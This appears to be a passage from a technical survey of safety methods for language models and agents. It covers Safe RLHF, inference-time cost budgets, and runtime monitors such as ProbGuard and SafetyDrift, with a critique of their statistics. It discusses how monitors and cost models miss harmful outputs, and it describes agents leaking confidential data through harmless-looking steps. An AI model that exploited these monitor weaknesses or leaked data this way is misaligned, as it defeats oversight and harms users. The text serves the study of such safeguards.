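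Dai and colleagues wanted C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every response y to every prompt x. They found this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average instead:

maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ −d

This is a CMDP with budget κ = −d. The cost model scores the complete response, so the problem has the same form as the three-route example.

The learner adjusts the Lagrange multiplier ν on a logarithmic scale, which keeps it positive. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that also handle images, gives the rule as

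ln ν ← ln ν + α·ν·(E[C] + d)

with a moving average of recent scores in place of E[C]. For small steps, the change in ν is proportional to ν². A multiplier that has fallen to 0.1 therefore reacts to a violation only a hundredth as strongly as a multiplier of 1.

The average cost is a poor measure of how often the model writes something harmful, because harmless responses have negative costs that offset the harmful ones. If 10 per cent of responses have a cost of 9 and the rest have a cost of −1, the average is zero. Markov's inequality doesn't apply directly, because it requires costs that are never negative. If no cost is below −10, we can add 10 to every cost and apply it, but a margin of d = 2 then guarantees only that at most 80 per cent of responses have an original cost of zero or more.

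Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and ran three rounds of training. Crowdworkers labelled 53.08 per cent of the original model's responses to the evaluation prompts as harmful, compared with 2.45 per cent of the final model's. Human evaluators and GPT-4 also rated the final model more helpful. Some of the improvement probably came from better data, because from the second round on the researchers added prompts that had provoked harmful responses.

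They also compared the adjusted multiplier with seven fixed penalties between 0.01 and 100, and every fixed penalty gave a worse balance of helpfulness and harmlessness. But seven values cover that range coarsely, so a penalty between two of them might have done as well. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returned to a fixed penalty.

### Stricter limits on the same score

Later work has mostly kept the separate reward and cost models and changed the constraint. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) splits the data in two. It uses one part to train a candidate model and the other to compute an upper bound, at a chosen confidence level, on that model's expected harm. If the bound is too high, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. This protects against sampling error in the estimate of average harm, but the constraint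 still applies only to that average.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) addresses the rare, very harmful responses that an average can hide. It compares the new model's costs with those of a reference model and aims for

P(cost > b) ≤ P_ref(cost > b) for every b

This amounts to a run-cost threshold at every budget b, with each permitted probability taken from the reference model. The requirement is demanding if the reference model is already safe, but with Alpaca-7B as the reference, it would allow about half of all responses to be harmful.

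### A safety budget for each response

Other methods leave the model's weights unchanged and control its output at inference time, when it answers a prompt. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) does this while still trading reward against cost. In *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025), Ji, Ramesh and colleagues instead give each response its own budget. They add the remaining budget to the state, as Sootla and colleagues did for robots, and impose an infinite penalty once the budget runs out.

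By their theorem, an optimal policy with finite expected cost under this penalty stays within the budget with probability 1, because any positive chance of an infinite penalty would make the expected cost infinite.

The implemented algorithm, InferenceGuard, only approximates that policy. It samples several short continuations from the language model, keeps the best ones and repeats. A small network, the critic, uses the model's internal state to predict whether the finished response will stay within the budget and how good it will be. The algorithm also replaces the infinite penalty with a large finite one. It can choose only among continuations that the model produces, so it may not find a safe one.

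Ji and colleagues used a budget of 10 and took the cost model from Dai and colleagues. With Alpaca-7B, 91.04 per cent of responses stayed within the budget and the rest exceeded it, although the paper describes the method as "almost surely" safe. With Beaver-7B-v3, which had already been trained with Safe RLHF, every response stayed within the budget. Lagrangian versions of other search methods sometimes had a reasonable average cost, but none kept every response within the budget.

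Even the 100 per cent figure refers to the learned score. The experiment uses the same kind of score to guide the search and to judge whether the result is safe, so it can't reveal harmful responses that the cost model misses. In tests by Dai and colleagues, a cost model trained on data from all three rounds classified about 86 per cent of responses correctly as safe or harmful. Suppose that half of a language model's responses are harmful and that a cost model misclassifies 14 per cent of each kind. If a filter accepts only responses with a safe score, 14 per cent of the accepted responses are harmful, even though all of them satisfy the constraint. A search that tries many continuations until one passes may do worse, because it has more chances to find a harmful response that the cost model scores as safe.

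The theorem also assumes that costs are never negative. If harmless tokens had negative costs, they would increase the budget for harmful ones later in the response. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks (prompts written to make a model break its rules) to future work.

A cost limit for each run is more convincing when a program can measure the cost directly. *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (2025) limits the number of tokens a model uses for reasoning and gives a reward only if the whole run stays within the limit. Tokens can be counted exactly, but limiting them restricts computation, not harm.

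### Checking a model's decisions

Model checking is straightforward when the language model acts in an environment that is already a small MDP, because the language model can be treated like any other policy. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) describes the current state to the language model in a prompt, turns its answer into an action, and builds the resulting Markov chain for Storm to check. The method works, but the language models generally performed worse than policies from deep reinforcement learning, and querying them took most of the running time. In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026), a model checker tests whether plans meet thresholds such as reaching each goal with probability at least 0.8.

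An agent that reads files and sends email has no ready-made model of states and transition probabilities, so somebody has to build one. A threshold computed from that model is valid for the real agent only if the states include everything relevant to the harm, the transition probabilities stay the same in use, and a program can recognise a bad state. There is little evidence that real agents meet these conditions. The main experiments so far use a household simulator, simulated office tasks and a file-system sandbox.

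### ProbGuard

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025, first released as Pro2Guard) describes an agent's situation with a few yes-or-no facts. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for more than ten minutes. Each combination of answers is a state, and the state in which the stove is on and the robot has been out of the kitchen for more than ten minutes is unsafe.

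The tool records runs of the agent and counts how often each state follows another. In one example, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next 31 of those times, which gives a transition probability of about 0.17. The tool also adds one to the count of every physically possible transition, so that one missing from the data doesn't get probability zero.

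The result is a Markov chain whose transition probabilities reflect the agent's behavior. PRISM computes the probability of staying safe from each state. If this probability drops below a threshold θ, the monitor either stops the run or adds a warning to the agent's prompt. In the notation used so far, the permitted failure probability is λ = 1 − θ.

Wang and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated household tasks, using an agent based on the language model GPT-4o-mini. The last column is the unsafe rate divided by the completion rate.

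| Intervention | θ | Unsafe | Completed | Unsafe runs per 100 completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% | 68 |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% | 60 |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% | 52 |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% | 26 |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% | 25 |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% | 29 |

Raising θ from 0.7 to 0.9 halved both unsafe runs and completed tasks. Stopping half of the remaining runs at random would have had about the same effect. Warnings gave a much better trade-off. The agent that received them had a third as many unsafe runs as the unmonitored agent and completed four-fifths as many tasks.

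However, only stopping runs can enforce the threshold. If the chain is accurate, the monitor either stops a run at the start or lets it begin with a failure probability of at most 1 − θ. Stopping the run later can only lower that probability. A warning changes the agent's behaviour, so a chain learned from runs without warnings no longer describes that behaviour. A threshold of θ = 0.9 permits a failure probability of 10 per cent, but 14.1 per cent of the runs with warnings were unsafe.

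The chains are also imprecise, because Wang and colleagues recorded only 30 runs per task. They calculate that the household tasks would need between 530 and 100,000 runs to keep the error in the computed probability within 0.1 at 95% confidence. An error of 0.1 is already as large as the total failure probability allowed at θ = 0.9. They present the monitor as a practical warning system rather than a certified one.

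False alarms are another problem. Wang and colleagues measured the monitor's false-alarm rate on Apollo, a driving system that doesn't use a language model. On safe drives, the rate was zero at θ = 0.3, 75 per cent at 0.5 and 100 per cent at 0.7.

### When the states leave something out

*SafetyDrift* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) studies office agents that leak data through a series of harmless-looking steps, such as reading a confidential file, summarising it and emailing the summary. The state records the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful tool it has used and whether its actions can be undone. Fixed rules assign each state one of five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated". Dhodapkar and Pishori estimated the transition probabilities from 357 runs of an agent based on Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated tasks.

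Across all tasks, an agent at the "mild" level had a 46.3 per cent chance of a violation within five steps, compared with 29.5 per cent at the "critical" level. The mild level should have the lower chance, but the risk level leaves out the type of task, much as the robot's model in the earlier example left out the wet floor. All 100 runs on research and communication tasks ended in a violation, as did 80 of 100 on data handling, but only 6 of 157 on system administration and debugging.

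Dhodapkar and Pishori built a separate chain for each type of task. On 72 test runs, their monitor detected 94.7 per cent of the violations and raised false alarms on 11.8 per cent of the safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately detected 52.6 per cent of the violations and raised false alarms on 38.2 per cent of the safe runs.

The task type alone may explain most of this success. Over all 357 runs, a monitor that ignored the agent's actions and flagged every communication and data-handling task would catch 180 of the 186 violations (96.8 per cent) and flag 20 of the 171 safe runs (11.7 per cent). The experiment therefore gives little evidence that the Markov chain detects violations better than task type alone.

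The definition of a violation is also doubtful, because the labels depend on which tool the agent used and how sensitive the data was, not on what the agent sent. So an email with all personal details removed can count as a leak.

### Modelling the tools instead of the agent

A Markov chain that includes the agent's behaviour goes out of date when the developer installs a new language model or changes the prompt. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) avoids this by modelling only how the environment responds to each tool call. In their MDP, the actions are types of tool call, and one action stops the agent and hands control to a person. A shield lists the permitted calls in each state, as the permissive policies of Junges and colleagues do.

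Baheri and Wei build a robust MDP from logs and compute its highest failure probability over every way of choosing among the calls a shield permits. This bound holds, with a chosen confidence, for any language model used with the shield. Seven controllers, six of them built on open language models, had no unsafe outcomes in 1,050 episodes. If the episodes are independent, the average failure probability was below about 0.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence.

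The guarantee requires a lot of data. With 100 state-action pairs, three possible outcomes for each and an overall confidence of 0.95, the formula requires about 1,900 logged calls per pair to keep the extra risk at each step to at most 0.05. The designer must also list every possible outcome of each call, because leaving one out invalidates the guarantee.

Baheri and Wei calculate how much the bound rises if the states leave out information. If the missing information can shift the outcome probabilities of any call by half a percentage point, the bound for a 20-step task rises by up to 10 percentage points. The transition probabilities must also be the same whichever model makes the call. This assumption is reasonable for a file system, but less so for a person who answers the agent's emails and may react to how they are written.

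### Recognising a bad state

Some bad states are easy to define. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) gives the example of a shopping assistant that must keep the user's bank balance above their monthly cost of living. A program can check the balance exactly. It is harder to check whether an email contains private information, and a detector will sometimes be wrong.

*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) gives upper bounds on the probability of breaking a security rule when such detectors can fail. The bounds don't assume that failures are independent, because two detectors may miss the same unusual wording. They still depend on knowing each detector's error rate on the text that the agent actually writes.
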